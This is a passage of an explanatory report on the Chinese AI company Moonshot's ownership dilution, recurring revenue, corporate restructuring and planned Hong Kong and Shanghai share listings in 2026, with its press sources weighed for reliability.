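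The funding rounds suggest that this is the case at Moonshot. If investors bought newly issued shares at the valuations in the table, the rounds from August 2024 to July 2026 reduced every existing holding by about 9, 12, 6, 4, 10 and 10 per cent in turn. (This assumes that the March 2026 round raised about $700 million, the amount left over when the other rounds are subtracted from DoNews's total for the half-year to May.) The result is roughly as follows:

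- Investors in these six rounds would own about 41 per cent of the company.
- Alibaba's original 36 per cent would have shrunk to about 21 per cent.
- Everyone else would own the remaining 38 per cent.

"Everyone else" includes Yang, his co-founders, the staff, Recurrent AI and the earliest investors. Yang's economic share would therefore be below 38 per cent, probably well below. The estimate would be too low if Alibaba had sold some of its shares or if investors had bought part of their holdings from existing owners. Yang's shares could also carry extra votes, which founders often use to keep control.

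### Recurring revenue

Annual recurring revenue is current income from subscriptions and usage, projected over a year. A company that takes in $25 million in a month reports $300 million, although it may never have earned that much in a year. Moonshot reached these levels in 2026:

- **$100 million in early March**, after the release of K2.5 in January.
- **$200 million in April**, according to Bloomberg. 钛媒体's *ARR破3亿美元，月之暗面估值增至315亿美元* gives May.
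- **$300 million in mid-June**, a month before K3.

The first two figures come partly from Wang Xinyu, a partner at Longzhu, which led the May round and so had an interest in presenting Moonshot as a success. At these rates, Moonshot's actual revenue in the first half of 2026 was probably less than $100 million. Revenue was growing very fast, but ChinaTechNews noted in July that Z.ai was larger, with annual sales on course for $1 billion.

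Figures since K3 are less reliable. On 18 July, two days after the launch, Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, wrote that recurring revenue had grown several-fold. Two days is a very short period for projecting a year's revenue, and Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on 19 July.

The research company Sacra's profile of Moonshot puts annualised revenue at about $1 billion in August and reports a target of $2 billion by the end of the year. But DoNews' *月之暗面拟赴港沪两地上市，估值约500亿美元*, a machine-written news digest from 10 September, says Moonshot expected to reach $1 billion only at the end of the year. Sacra's August figure would mean revenue more than tripled in two months. This is possible after a launch that filled Moonshot's servers, but neither figure comes from published accounts.

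In July, investors valued Moonshot at about 117 times its June recurring revenue. If Sacra's estimate for August is right, a $50 billion valuation is about 50 times revenue, so the valuation had risen more slowly than revenue.

Sacra also reports that revenue from abroad overtook revenue from China in February 2026, and that more than 70 per cent of new users after K3 came from outside China. Kimi's monthly users had fallen from over 20 million to about 9 million by the end of 2025. Moonshot now depends less on its Chinese chatbot and more on foreign customers, including developers who pay for its models, so any American restriction on Chinese models would affect it more than before. The K3 licence could bring in more income from abroad, and China Money Network reported in September that Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

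### Yang changes his mind about a listing

In his December 2025 letter, Yang wrote that Moonshot had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash and was in no hurry to go public. He argued that it could raise more from private investors, and that its last two rounds had each brought in more than most companies raise when they list. He planned to spend the new money on expanding its chip supply "more aggressively" and on training K3, with some set aside for staff bonuses and buying back employees' share options.

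By 26 March 2026 the company was considering a Hong Kong listing after all. China Daily's *Moonshot is said to consider Hong Kong IPO as AI stocks flourish* (2026) reported early talks with the investment banks CICC and Goldman Sachs about an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

The success of two rivals probably influenced this decision. Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax had listed in Hong Kong in January, and by mid-February the stock market valued them at about $29 billion and $34 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026). Private investors were then valuing Moonshot at about a third as much. After K3, Yang wanted to speed up the listing because the opportunity that follows a breakthrough closes sooner than most people expect, according to 华尔街见闻's *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值*.

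### Moving the company to China

Moonshot first had to dismantle its "red-chip" structure, in which investors own a Chinese business through a foreign holding company. It told shareholders in May 2026 that it would do so. CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) explains that the Chinese government had become stricter about companies that seek to list outside the mainland. The Information also attributes the change to new Chinese rules.

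Such a move usually has three steps:

1. Investors exchange their shares in the foreign holding company for shares in the Chinese company, or sell them and buy in again.
2. The companies end the contracts through which the holding company controlled the Chinese business.
3. The Chinese company becomes a joint-stock company, the legal form it needs to sell shares to the public.

The work was still unfinished on 10 September, according to DoNews. 红星资本局 reports that Moonshot had registered as a joint-stock company by 6 October. The exchange of shares should eventually make the Chinese register a better guide to who owns the company, so Yang's 51.8 per cent may already be out of date.

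The move also places Moonshot more firmly under Chinese law. State-backed investors joined at about the same time, with China Mobile investing in the May round and the National AI Industry Investment Fund reportedly in July. Their holdings are not public, so the extent of their influence is unclear.

### The Hong Kong filing and the Shanghai plan

In August, IFR, a Reuters publication, reported that Moonshot might apply for a Hong Kong listing that month. The company called this inaccurate. On 2 September, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot had applied confidentially, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) dates the application to that week. This time Moonshot said only that it had no comment and nothing to disclose.

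A confidential application lets the exchange examine a company's accounts before the public sees them. Moonshot can therefore answer the regulators' questions without revealing its costs to competitors, but outsiders have to wait for a prospectus to learn whether it makes a profit on any of its products.

According to early reports, Moonshot hoped to raise $3 billion. A day later Bloomberg reported a figure of up to $5 billion and added Bank of America to the list of banks, which already included CICC, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank. If Moonshot were worth $50 billion before the sale, new investors would get about 6 per cent of the company for $3 billion or 9 per cent for $5 billion.

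*Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026), an article in The Next Web, argues that American export rules restricted the chips Moonshot could buy but not its access to money. The participation of American banks supports this, but the argument goes too far, because separate American rules have restricted US investment in some Chinese AI companies since January 2025. Those rules exempt publicly traded shares, so a listing could make it easier for American investors to buy shares in Moonshot.

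A second listing might follow on Shanghai's STAR Market, which specialises in technology companies. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributes the plan to the company's need for cash and the long queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. DoNews adds that AI shares had been weak in Hong Kong. A Shanghai listing would also let Moonshot raise money from mainland investors, but it would do little to shorten the wait because it would come after the Hong Kong listing.

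The expected listing date has moved back several times. In July a listing before the end of 2026 seemed possible. The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4* gave the fourth quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027. The last private round also took longer than planned. Moonshot had told investors that it would close on 27 August, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round*, but news of the closing came only on 6 October.

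The October reports put the listing in the first quarter of 2027 but said the date might change again. They also said Moonshot could begin preliminary talks with investors in October. No newer timetable appears to have become public by early December 2026. The listing still needs regulators' approval.
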